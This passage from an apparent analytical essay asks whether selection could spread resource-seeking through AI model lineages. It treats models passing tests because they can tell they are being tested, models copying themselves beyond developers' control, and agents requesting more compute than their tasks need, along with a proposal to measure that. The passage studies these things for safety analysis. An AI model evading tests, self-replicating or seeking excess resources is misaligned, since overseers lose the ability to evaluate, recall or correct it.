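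Several stages of testing are much better than one if they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each catch half of the offending models will let one in eight through. But if a model passes the first check because it can tell when it is being tested, it will probably pass the others too, and nearly half of the offenders may get through. The GPT-6.1 Astra tests found a problem, but they can't show how many problems similar tests have missed.

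### Lineages outside their developers' control

In all these cases, people decided which models to copy, keep or withdraw. Tests have shown that current models can copy themselves under some conditions, but that ability alone does not create the feral population that Boudry and Friederich warn about.

A feral lineage would not appear in the Hugging Face records, which cover models on a public website and not programs running on rented or hijacked servers. The records do include an intermediate case, in which derivatives are released under licences that omit the original developer's restrictions. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include its terms, which forbid certain uses. When fine-tunes of Gemma models change licence, they most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains these restrictions. Laufer and colleagues note that such changes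 may breach the original agreement.

These lineages remain in a breeder setting because somebody still decided to make each new model, but the original developer does not control the later breeders or the terms on which the lineages spread. OpenAI could withdraw a bad update to GPT-4o within days because the model ran on computers OpenAI controlled. IBM could not do the same for Granite. If someone found that all 146 descendants had inherited a dangerous habit, the people running them would each have to replace or retrain their own. Even if they did this for nine in ten of the models, about 15 would still have the habit, and people could keep copying those.

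Premise 4 of the general argument, that nothing removes resource-seeking as fast as selection spreads it, is therefore more plausible for open models than for closed ones.

### Which assumptions hold

| Assumption | How far it holds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems vary | Observed | Open models differ in many traits, and GPT-6.1 Astra differed from its predecessor in staying within its authorised scope |
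| Some last longer or leave more descendants | Observed | Two of Granite's eighteen direct offspring had offspring of their own, and protests delayed GPT-4o's retirement |
| Later systems resemble earlier ones | Observed for labels, partly for behaviour | Family resemblance on Hugging Face, and preferences that pass between models with a shared base |
| There are many generations | Partly met | Nearly 40 in some open lineages, but far fewer in many others |
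| Nothing removes resource-seeking fast enough | Doubtful for closed models, less so for open ones | OpenAI withdrew or held back two models, but nobody can recall every copy of an open one |
| Lineages last without human approval | Ability to copy shown, persistence not measured | Tests of self-copying |
| Resource-seeking is heritable | Not measured | None of these studies followed it from parent to child |
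| Resource-seeking raises fitness | Not measured | None of these studies compared the success of systems with more and less of it |

The last two rows matter most, because the rest could be true of a population in which selection favoured modest and obedient agents. Both can be measured in principle. A cloud company that hosts thousands of agents could estimate how much more computing power each one requests than its tasks need, then count how many copies customers were running a year later. It could also check whether fine-tunes of the agents that over-requested did the same. To rule out founder effects, it would have to compare agents built on the same base model. To test whether over-requesting caused the difference in the number of copies, it could limit the extra computing power for a random half of the agents and see whether the over-requesting ones lost their advantage.
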